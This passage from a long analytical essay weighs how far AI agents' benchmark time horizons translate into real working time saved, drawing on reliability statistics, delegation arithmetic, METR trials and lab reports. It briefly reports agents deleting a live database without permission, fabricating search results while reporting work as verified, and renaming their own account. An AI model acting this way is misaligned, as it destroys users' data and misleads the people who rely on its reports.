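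*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) came closer to a controlled comparison. It tested models on mathematics and programming problems and sometimes changed the problem while a model was still reasoning. Performance fell by up to 60% when the change came late. These models only had to answer a question, with no files to repair or messages to withdraw, so an agent in the middle of a long job might do worse. However, models have improved a great deal since then.

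Speed also matters when the environment changes while the agent works. On a static test, the only drawback of extra reasoning is the money it costs. Meta's Gaia2 benchmark (2025) instead simulates a phone on which messages arrive and deadlines pass while the model reasons. GPT-5, set to reason at length, had the best overall score at 42% but failed the time-sensitive tasks.

Agents also need some sense of how much time has passed to cope with deadlines. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told agents how long to work on a task, from about a minute to several days. OpenAI's Astra generally kept to the requested time and Anthropic's Fable did not, although both are among the strongest models. When agents weren't told how long to work, they tended to overestimate how long they would take. An agent can evidently be good at completing tasks but lack a sense of time, in which case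 it may not realise that a reply is overdue.

Agents often fail to act on information they already have. Wang and colleagues found that 72% of their failed runs contained evidence against the agent's mistake before the failure, and that no agent acted on it in 88% of those runs. Mark's office workers had nearly the opposite problem, since they interrupted their work for almost anything. A useful agent would have to ignore most messages but notice the one that changes the task.

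### Work that continues overnight

The waiting discussed so far counts against agents, but measuring by human working time also leaves out one of their biggest advantages, which is that they can run continuously. A person with a 40-hour week and an allowance of 15% of the shift spends 34 hours a week on the task. An agent can run for all 168 hours, about five times as long.

At 6 p.m. on a Friday, a manager hands over a task with a human time of 40 hours. A person who starts on Monday morning will finish the following Monday. An agent will finish by 10 a.m. on Sunday, even if it works no faster than a person. The time horizon doesn't reflect this difference, so a comparison based on human time understates what an employer gains on work that can proceed without questions, such as searching a large body of code for one kind of fault.

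The advantage shrinks quickly if the agent needs help. Suppose the weekend task has four points where the agent might need to ask a question, and it has a 90% chance of managing alone at each. It will get through all four in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of cases. Otherwise, it will stop and wait until Monday morning, unless it guesses. If a manager spends half an hour on Friday answering the likely questions in advance, that could save more time than using a model that runs twice as fast.

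## Edge cases and rare failures

Edge cases are unusual instances of a task that the ordinary procedure does not handle, and they can take up a large share of the total time. Suppose an accounts clerk processes 100 invoices. Ninety-eight take 5 minutes each. The other two take 3 hours each, one because the goods never arrived and the other because the supplier has apparently changed its bank details. These two edge cases are 2% of the invoices but take 360 of the clerk's 850 minutes, or 42%.

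Average completion times don't reveal rare, slow cases. Suppose a clerk processes 100 invoices, of which 98 take five minutes each and two take three hours each. The median time is 5 minutes, and the geometric mean, which METR uses, is 5.4. An industrial engineer would probably use the ordinary mean of 8.5 minutes, because it gives the right total for all 100. But that mean no longer applies once a machine takes over the ordinary invoices. An agent that handled those 98 correctly would have a 98% success rate but remove only 58% of the work, and each invoice left for the clerk would take three hours.

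Someone turning this job into a test task would almost certainly pick an ordinary invoice, which is typical and doesn't require calling the supplier. The agent's score would then be accurate for five-minute invoices but wouldn't measure how well it handles the work that takes up the other 42% of the clerk's time.

### Repairs that the manual did not cover

The anthropologist Julian Orr spent years following the technicians who serviced Xerox photocopiers. Orr (2000) wrote in *Lessons from Frankenstein on Technology and Society* that the company saw their job as the "rote repair of identical broken machines". According to Orr and Crowfoot (1992) in *Design by Anecdote*, the company's official position was that technicians only had to know how to read and use hand tools, because the service manual would direct everything else.

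The machines differed in practice, and their users caused many of the faults. One copier suddenly began making very faint copies. The technician could find no cause and finally changed the toner because there was nothing left to try. The new toner fixed the problem, but the technician didn't understand why until a user mentioned refilling the bottle with toner for a different model, which needed the opposite electrical charge. The fault was hard to diagnose because technicians tended to think only about the machine.

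In *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, Brand retells another of Orr's cases. Xerox had improved a circuit board so that a short circuit in one part would no longer burn out the board. After the change, the same short circuit made the copier shut down with a misleading error code, and the manual's instructions for that code didn't mention the faulty part. Two technicians took four hours to find it. The improvement had created an edge case that nobody knew about when the engineers wrote the manual.

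In 1991, Xerox researchers showed technicians an expert system, a program meant to diagnose faults. The technicians called it ingenious but said it covered only common faults they already knew how to fix. Orr later watched technicians use an expert system in the field and knew of only one real problem it had solved.

Modern agents may do much better than expert systems did, because they can reason about faults that nobody programmed them to handle. But people who build test suites, like those who built expert systems, can include only the cases they know about.

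Xerox had more success with Eureka, a database where technicians recorded solutions they had found themselves. In a two-month trial in France, 40 technicians with the database had about 10% lower parts costs and service times than 40 without it. An agent could search such a database in seconds. But the database covers only faults that somebody has already solved, and Orr found that new kinds of failure appeared all the time.

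### What automation leaves to people

Automating the ordinary cases can also make the exceptions harder to handle. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) studied this problem mainly in industrial plants, where an operator watches an automatic system and takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate what they can, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks.

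These tasks need more skill than the old job, but the operator now gets less practice. Experienced operators adjust a process with a few well-timed actions, whereas someone who has only watched for months may overcorrect. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to find out, but someone responding to an alarm has no time for this. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which seldom need help, may require the most operator training.

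The invoice clerk would have a milder version of this problem. By processing ordinary invoices, the clerk learns what each supplier charges and whom to call there. A clerk who sees only the exceptions has to look these things up. If each exception then took four hours instead of three, the agent would save 370 of the original 850 minutes, or 44% instead of 58%.

Part of Bainbridge's argument depends on operators having to act quickly. A plant operator may have only minutes to prevent an accident, while a clerk can spend an afternoon reading old correspondence, which an agent could summarise. The loss of knowledge happens more slowly and is harder to fix. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned by running plants by hand, which later operators could not be expected to have.

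### How many tests it takes to rule out rare failures

A 50% time horizon depends mostly on tasks that an agent often fails, so it provides little information about failures that happen once in 100 tasks. Extending the fitted curve to 99% gives an estimate that depends on the curve's assumed shape. The alternative is to run many tasks and count the failures.

Suppose an agent fails each task with probability f. Its chance of passing n independent tasks in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

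(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

For small f, the logarithm of the left side is about −nf, and ln 0.05 is about −3. Therefore

f ≈ 3/n

If no failures occur in n attempts, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for these researchers, recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that seeing no cases does not mean there is no risk.

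An agent has to pass 300 tasks without a failure to demonstrate 99% reliability at 95% confidence. A single failure raises the upper bound on its failure rate to about 1.6%, and the agent would then need roughly 470 tasks in total, with no further failures, to bring the bound back to 1%.

In METR's January 2026 note, Kwa also estimated that about 300 tasks are needed, but for each band of task lengths. Drug researchers apply the same reasoning to groups of patients, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If none of 3,000 patients has a side effect, the upper bound on its rate is 0.1%, but if only 300 of them were elderly, the bound for elderly patients is 1%. An agent that passed all 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's January 2026 suite could still fail nearly one in ten tasks of that length.

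Running each task several times does not solve the problem, because agents tend to pass or fail the same task every time. Six attempts at each of 50 tasks therefore provide less information about rare failures than one attempt at each of 300 different tasks. The tasks also have to be highly diverse, since 300 similar invoices might not include the kind that would cause the agent to fail. Timing two people on each of 300 tasks that last 32 hours would take 19,200 hours of work and cover only one band of task lengths.

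If 6 of the 300 tasks have wrong answers in their scoring programs, a perfect agent will score 98%. Kwa pointed out that METR would then estimate every model's 99% time horizon as zero, however reliable the models were. Reviewers could inspect every failure and remove the faulty tasks, but they would also have to look for scoring programs that accept bad work.

Jobs vary enormously in how much reliability they need. Epoch AI suggested that real tasks often require success rates of 95% or more, though it was unsure of the right figure in general. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cites a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, confirming this through tests alone would require three billion hours without a catastrophe. Aircraft engineers therefore have to rely largely on analysing the design, which is much harder for an AI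 model because nobody designed its behaviour part by part.

### Consistency on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests how consistently 18 AI models answer questions that people find easy and typically answer in about a minute, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout without making the question harder. Each model answered every question six times. From these results, the paper estimates how often a model would give 16 correct answers in a row, four to each question in a family.

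| Model | Correct on one try | Correct at least once in four tries | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 80.5% |

These were the five best models, and they averaged 86% on the strictest measure. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, only 61% of families would have all 16 answers correct. The models did better because their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions.

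In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant. All 18 models together got it wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 wrong answers on the other three questions combined. Reviewers had confirmed that the variant was unambiguous and followed the same logic as the others, so people had no obvious reason to expect it to be an edge case for the models.

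In about 8% of wrong answers, the model treated an unusual case as an ordinary one. It either solved the well-known version of a puzzle even though a detail had changed, or accepted a false premise. A clerk makes a similar mistake by paying an invoice as usual when the bank details have changed.

Kelly and colleagues included in the test only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The scores therefore don't measure how often a model will fail at ordinary office work. They are still a reason to test an agent on repeats and variants of a task before relying on a high score from single attempts.

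### Where mistakes enter long runs

An agent that makes a mistake early in a long task may build on it for hours. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs by teams of agents back to the earliest mistake that led to the failure. In the runs where they could measure its position, the median mistake came 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the mistake and the visible failure was 67% of the run.

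In 42% of the failed runs, the original mistake was a bad decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it never ran. One agent assigned to check a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully corrected the mistake. The agents typically made a new plan that changed their next action but kept the false belief behind the old plan, so they soon got stuck again.

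The early mistakes are also relevant to the shape of METR's curve. If the risk of a fatal mistake were constant, as in Ord's model, these mistakes would be spread more evenly across failed runs unless nearly every run failed. The results suggest that planning and the first few steps are riskier than what follows, so checking an agent's plan may catch more mistakes than checking at regular intervals. But failed runs often run long because agents repeat themselves, which makes the original mistake look earlier than it would in a run of normal length. An AI model did the annotation, and in 59% of the runs that allowed a comparison, its choice was within one step of the one people had marked as decisive.

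### The length of a task and the cost of failure

METR counts every failure equally, but some failures waste only the agent's time while others do lasting damage. The damage doesn't depend on how long the task takes a person. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database without permission during a freeze on software changes. Entering a command to delete a database takes a person seconds. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, in a short answer, that he could claim a discount after his trip, and the dispute went to a tribunal.

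The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" took 98 actions, but Wang and colleagues point out that only the renaming and one misdirected message changed anything outside the agent.

An employer can compare the two kinds of failure with a simple calculation. Let s be the money saved when an agent succeeds and c the cost when it fails. Ignoring the cost of running and checking the agent, delegating a task pays if (1 − f)s is greater than fc, which means that the failure rate f must be below

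s/(s + c)

Suppose a clerk costs $60 an hour and takes one minute to pay an invoice. An agent that does it instead saves $1, but if it pays into a new bank account whose details came from a fraudster, the company loses $100,000. To be worth using, the agent must fail less than about once in 100,000 payments. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 300,000 varied payments without a failure. Now suppose an agent tries to speed up a program, a task that would take a programmer 40 hours at the same wage. Success saves $2,400. Failure costs perhaps $100, because a speed test shows that the new version is no faster and the company keeps the old one. The agent is worth trying even if it fails 95% of the time.

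The payment would be by far the easier task on METR's curve, since it takes a person one minute and the search for a faster program takes 40 hours. But the payment needs a success rate above 99.999%, while the search needs only about 4%.

The harm from a failure also depends on when somebody checks the work. Li and colleagues give the example of a 100-step task in which an agent gets each step right 95% of the time. A single check at the end that repairs 99% of faulty results would leave an error in at most 1% of tasks. That may be good enough for a draft report, but a final check doesn't help if the agent deleted the database at step 40. They therefore recommend checking before any irreversible action.

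### When an unreliable agent is still useful

Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each original question. On the 136 questions in the final test, the people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models. This figure overstates human accuracy, because the final test left out questions that two or more people got wrong. Their accuracy on all 315 candidate questions was 80.3%. Each person answered a question only once, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' 86% across repeats and variants.

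People and models also tended to fail on different questions. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and were good at counting objects and reading text in images, where the models were weak. A person can therefore catch many of a model's mistakes, but a manager can't reliably predict those mistakes from what seems easy. Questions that all four people solved were no easier for the models than questions that only three solved.

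Companies protect themselves against human error with audits and second signatures. These work less well if the checker makes the same mistake. Copies of one model are especially likely to share mistakes, though people's mistakes are not fully independent either. When Kelly and colleagues asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty.

Another way to cope with an unreliable agent is to let it try again, but this helps less when its failures are concentrated on the same tasks. Five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would produce at least one success 97% of the time. But GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, so further attempts, however many, were unlikely to raise its success rate there much above two-thirds. On Humanity's First Exam, allowing four tries at a question instead of one raised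 the top five models' scores by only about one percentage point on average.

Further attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one succeeded. A computer can easily check a mathematical proof or a program with thorough tests. The suspicious invoice is harder to check, and each wrong attempt could send a payment to a fraudster. A person who checks every result may still miss rare mistakes. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour, and an agent that is right 98% of the time makes only one mistake in 50 cases.

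An agent that recognised the cases it couldn't handle would need much less checking. If it passed both difficult invoices to the clerk, the company would get the full 58% saving without paying a fraudster. There is little evidence on whether models can do this. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed some doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers did not count how often the models expressed doubt about correct answers, so we can't tell from these figures whether doubt made an answer more likely to be wrong.

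An unreliable agent is most useful when a wrong result is easy to spot and discard. A company could have an agent attempt munge_data several times on a copy of the files and keep a script whose output matches the examples. The script might still mishandle a record unlike any in the examples, so the company should keep the original files.

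## From completed tasks to working time saved

An agent that completes a two-hour task rarely saves two hours of working time. Someone has to explain the task, check the result, and redo the work if the result isn't good enough. The time a person would have needed is therefore the most an employer can save by delegating, and the actual saving may be much smaller or even negative.

### The cost of delegating a task

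Suppose an employee gives a task to an agent and redoes the whole thing by hand if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the employee will on average spend

instruction time + checking time + (1 − p) × redoing time

Suppose a task takes the employee 120 minutes, p is 0.5, and giving instructions takes 10 minutes. If checking takes 20 minutes, the total is 10 + 20 + 0.5 × 120 = 90 minutes, so delegating saves 30 minutes. If checking takes 50 minutes, the total is 120 minutes and delegating saves nothing. The agent's time horizon could be 120 minutes in both cases.

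If redoing the task takes as long as doing it in the first place, delegating saves time only when

instruction time + checking time < p × task time

At a 50% success rate, then, using the AI saves time only if instructing it and checking its work together take less than half as long as the task. The table gives the employee's total time for the 120-minute task at higher success rates.

| Agent's success rate | With 20 minutes of checking | With 50 minutes of checking |
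|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 80% | 54 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 98% | 32 minutes | 62 minutes |

In the bottom right-hand cell, instruction and checking take 60 of the 62 minutes. A perfect agent would save only two minutes more, unless the employee trusted it enough to check less.

Some results take much longer to check than others. Comparing a munge_data script's output with the example files takes a few minutes, but following an argument line by line may take days. OpenAI released a batch of AI-generated mathematics on October 6, 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, and more corrections followed later in the month, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

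The time saved also depends on who would otherwise do the work. METR's human times come from people who are new to the task. If an employee who knows the code needs only 40 minutes for a task that takes a newcomer 120, delegating it to the agent takes the employee 10 + 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 50 minutes on average, ten more than doing it without the agent.

The formula underestimates the time saved when failures are easy to repair. If the employee can correct a failed attempt in 30 minutes instead of starting again, the average time spent on the 120-minute task falls from 90 minutes to 45. The formula overestimates the savings if the employee misses some of the failures, because those failures then take up time later and elsewhere.

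Employees can also save time by learning what to delegate. Suppose an employee has three 120-minute tasks: one that the agent always completes, one that it always fails, and one that it completes half the time. Each delegated task takes 30 minutes of instruction and checking, and the employee redoes any task the agent fails. Delegating all three takes an average of 30 + 150 + 90 = 270 minutes. If the employee keeps the task the agent always fails and delegates the other two, the average total is 30 + 120 + 90 = 240 minutes. The time saved rises from 90 minutes to 120 with no improvement in the agent.

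### When only part of a project gets faster

Industrial engineers timed each element of a job separately, which makes it easy to calculate how much time a faster machine would save. In the pin-drilling job from 1954, drilling the hole took 0.26 of the 0.39 minutes. A drill ten times as fast would cut the total to 0.13 + 0.026 = 0.156 minutes, so the worker would produce 2.5 times as many pins in the same time.

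If a share f of a project's elapsed time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers with several processors in 1967. If work that takes 60% of a project's time becomes ten times faster, the whole project becomes about 2.2 times faster, or 1/(0.4 + 0.06). Even if that work took no time, the project would be only 2.5 times faster.

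A ten-week project would now take 4.6 weeks, and four of those weeks would be spent on the part that agents had not changed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) predicted this shift in the company's own laboratory, where the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks, possibly along with computing power.

The law also explains why counts of code are a poor measure of productivity. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the real gain. Under Brooks's old rule that coding takes a sixth of a software project's schedule, writing code eight times as fast would shorten the schedule by only about 15%.

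The assumption that everything else stays the same can be wrong in either direction. Eight times as much code may need more review, but agents at OpenAI have also reduced work outside coding. Researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of the main technical support channels. Several teams that held office hours for people with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them to work on other improvements.

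### METR's trials with software developers

The most direct way to find out whether AI saves time is to let people use it on some tasks and not on others. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, did this with 16 developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task.

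Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before the trial, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The delegation formula suggests why. These developers knew their code well, so they would have finished most tasks quickly anyway, and they accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions but still had to read the ones they rejected. The result is now outdated, because the tools were from February to June 2025 and agents have improved greatly since then, but people still quote it as if it described AI tools in general.

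METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. When AI was allowed, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR (2026) called these figures an unreliable signal and thought the true saving was probably larger.

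AI had become too popular to test in this way. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to put up with working without AI.

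Leaving a single task out of a trial can hide the whole effect of AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, the trial will show no saving. METR judged that only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, so the real bias was presumably smaller than this, but nobody knows by how much.

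Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when METR did not allow AI on it, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers mostly gave up on the slow tasks, the recorded times without AI would be too short, which would again hide some of AI's benefit. Others produced better code or more documentation in one condition, with or without AI, than in the other, so the times being compared were not always for the same work.

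Agents that work unattended also made task times harder to measure, because developers often did something else while they waited. A developer who switches between several agents all afternoon may not be able to say how long any one task took.

The independent reanalysis *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) looked for variation behind METR's overall speed-up of about 6% and found speed-ups from 5% to 25%, depending on the context. One calculation gave an average of 20%, but it used values chosen to favour a high speed-up in order to see how much selection could matter.

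METR's November 2026 pilot with Claude Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 avoided most of these difficulties by giving all participants the same task and assigning the models at random. Participants didn't have to give up AI and couldn't withhold tasks. The speed-up of 1.8 therefore compares the two models on a single optimisation problem, and an employer can't use it to estimate how much time either model saves compared with working unaided.

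Asking people is much cheaper. O'Reilly describes a survey of 132 Anthropic engineers in late 2025, who reported a 50% gain in productivity. But METR's first trial showed that developers can be wrong about whether AI has helped them. Anthropic cited a staff survey in its February 2026 report on the risks of its models. METR (2026) replied in May that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and how the questions were asked.

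### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

AI companies can also look at records of how their own staff use agents. For its September 2026 report, OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether other agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It sorted the tasks by estimated human time and counted only those for which it could find evidence of the outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July.

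Unlike METR, OpenAI did not time people on these tasks. If its estimates were double the true times, tasks in the two-to-four-hour band would take a person only one to two hours. Leaving out uncertain outcomes may also favour work with a clear result, such as fixing a broken program, over work whose value only becomes clear months later. OpenAI acknowledged that such measures were complex to develop and validate.

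A second OpenAI report followed in November, with a revised method. It estimated how often agents completed delegated tasks without any human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gave these figures:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If an agent has a 23% chance of completing a three-hour task, delegating the task saves time on average only if instruction and checking take less than 41 minutes. At a 46% success rate, the limit rises to 83 minutes. For a six-hour task with a 35% success rate, the limit is 126 minutes. Agents fail more often at the longer tasks, but each success saves more work, so delegating those tasks can save more time as long as they don't take much longer to explain and check.

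Success varied widely with the kind of work. OpenAI estimated that between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, compared with 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These differences make the rise since March hard to interpret, because researchers may have changed what they delegated. Suppose they delegate only monitoring and coding tasks, and agents' success rates stay fixed at 79% for monitoring and 25% for coding. If monitoring makes up a fifth of the tasks, the overall success rate is 36%. If researchers then learn to delegate more monitoring, and its share grows to three-fifths, the overall rate rises to 57% although the agents are no better. OpenAI warned that its figures did not isolate changes in capability.

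The change in delegation could also have hidden some of the improvement. In September OpenAI reported that researchers were handing over longer and more high-level tasks. Writing research and infrastructure code had been by far the largest use of agents in January, and by August technical help and monitoring had grown a lot too. If researchers came to trust the agents more and gave them harder tasks within each band, the success rate would have risen more slowly than the agents' ability. We can't tell from the published figures which effect was larger. OpenAI could find out by running the agents from March and October on the same sample of tasks.

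An agent can also be useful without completing a task unassisted. According to the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A researcher who spends five minutes correcting an agent during a six-hour task still saves most of the six hours, but one who has to step in every 20 minutes might save little or no time. Estimating the time saved would require OpenAI to publish how long the interventions took as well as how many tasks needed them.

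It did publish how long the agents ran. In October they averaged 5.7 eight-hour workdays for each researcher's workday, up from 3.1 in mid-August, although the two reports may have counted differently. Nobody can have closely inspected all of this work, because spending 90 minutes checking each agent workday would take a researcher more than eight and a half hours a day. The Rundown AI noted that running time is a poor measure of output quality, and that researchers interviewed for the report complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement.

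The same researchers value their agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents. If 60% of a team with agents produces as much as the full team without them, each remaining person must be about 1.7 times as productive. However, the question was hypothetical, and output is rarely proportional to headcount, since a smaller team also spends less time coordinating.

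### The pace of research at Anthropic

METR has tried to measure whether a whole laboratory is making faster progress, rather than adding up time saved on individual tasks. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. They conducted about 15 staff interviews and examined internal data on computing power, headcount, benchmark scores and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025.

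The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic calculates for its own models, including unreleased ones. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

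A company can improve its models faster for reasons unrelated to AI assistance, such as more computers or more staff. Anthropic has no second laboratory working without AI for comparison. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72, so AI assistance alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times its old level.

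If these figures are right, agents must be doing far more than speeding up a few tasks. By Amdahl's law, if only 60% of a research programme's work is accelerated, that part must go six times faster to double the programme's overall speed. This calculation assumes a fixed list of work, but a laboratory with cheap programming labour can run experiments it would otherwise have skipped, and it may make faster progress without saving researchers any time.

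Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR disclosed that it had removed most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to give its highest-level conclusions and published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz regretted that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but readers can't see its reasoning, and a single bottleneck could severely limit the gain.

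Anthropic's public and private claims also differed. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

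The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. The difference matters because Anthropic uses a doubling of research speed as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

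### Time savings estimated by AI models

Trials are slow and surveys are unreliable, so researchers have begun to use AI models to estimate how much time people have saved by working with AI. The model reads a record of a conversation and estimates how long a skilled person would have needed to do the task without AI. Dividing this estimate by the time the user actually spent gives the speed-up. Because nobody has to repeat the tasks, the method can cover thousands of them.

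In November 2025, Anthropic used Claude to estimate the working time saved in 100,000 conversations with Claude. It estimated that the tasks would have taken people about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that using Claude cut the time by about 80%. A cut of that size would reduce a 90-minute task to 18 minutes.

To test the estimates, Anthropic reworded the instructions to Claude, and the answers changed little. It also had Claude estimate the length of software tasks for which developers had recorded both their own estimate and the actual time. The rank correlation with the actual times was 0.44 for Claude's estimates and 0.50 for the developers', so Claude was only slightly worse at telling long tasks from short ones.

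A rank correlation depends only on the order of the tasks. If all of Claude's estimates had been three times too long, the correlation would have been the same, but a task it estimated at 90 minutes would have taken 30 without AI. With AI it took 18 minutes, so the real saving would have been 40% instead of 80%. Getting the same answer from reworded instructions doesn't rule out such an error, because a model can make the same mistake consistently. The makers of MTM's tables, by contrast, timed real workers before they published a time for reaching ten inches.

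The other half of the calculation, the time the task takes with AI, is harder to check because a conversation log doesn't record what the person did afterwards. If they spent another 30 minutes verifying the answer and fitting it into a document, the 90-minute task took 48 minutes and the saving was 47%. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not count this time, which is the checking time in the delegation formula and can be long enough to eliminate the saving.

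Anthropic also publishes an index of the share of its research that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If people spent 20 minutes supervising and checking Claude's work for every hour the work would have taken them, a 26% share would free about 17% of their time.

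METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists automated transcript analysis among the possible replacements for its developer trials. METR tried this method on the Claude Code sessions of seven of its technical staff and estimated speed-ups ranging from about 1.5 to 13 times. It treated these figures as upper limits on the real productivity gain, because people use agents for work they would never have done by hand.

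Suppose a researcher spends 20 minutes getting an agent to make an interactive chart that would take six hours to program by hand. An AI model that read the transcript would estimate an 18-fold speed-up and a saving of 5 hours 40 minutes. But without the agent, the researcher would have drawn a rough graph in ten minutes, so using the agent took ten minutes longer, though the interactive chart may well be better.

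## Forecasting automation from the trend

A forecast from METR's chart that AI will do most office work contains three predictions: the time horizon will keep growing, agents will then do real tasks of that length, and employers will need far fewer people. METR can check the first every few months, and companies can check the second against their own records. The third would show up in employment statistics, probably late.

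### How earlier forecasts turned out

METR's original forecast has so far underestimated progress. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours, about four times what the seven-month trend implied.

Other forecasters expected faster growth than occurred. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* having seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by then. GPT-5 had just been measured at 2 hours 17 minutes.

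The best-known forecast of rapid progress is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. One method behind the scenario extended METR's trend until it reached a "superhuman coder". *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defines this as an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

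The graph published with the scenario projected an 80% time horizon of about four hours by the end of 2025. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) noted that GPT-5's time horizon was 25 minutes, and a reader replied that this was strong evidence against the accelerating growth in the graph. The following February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 70 minutes.

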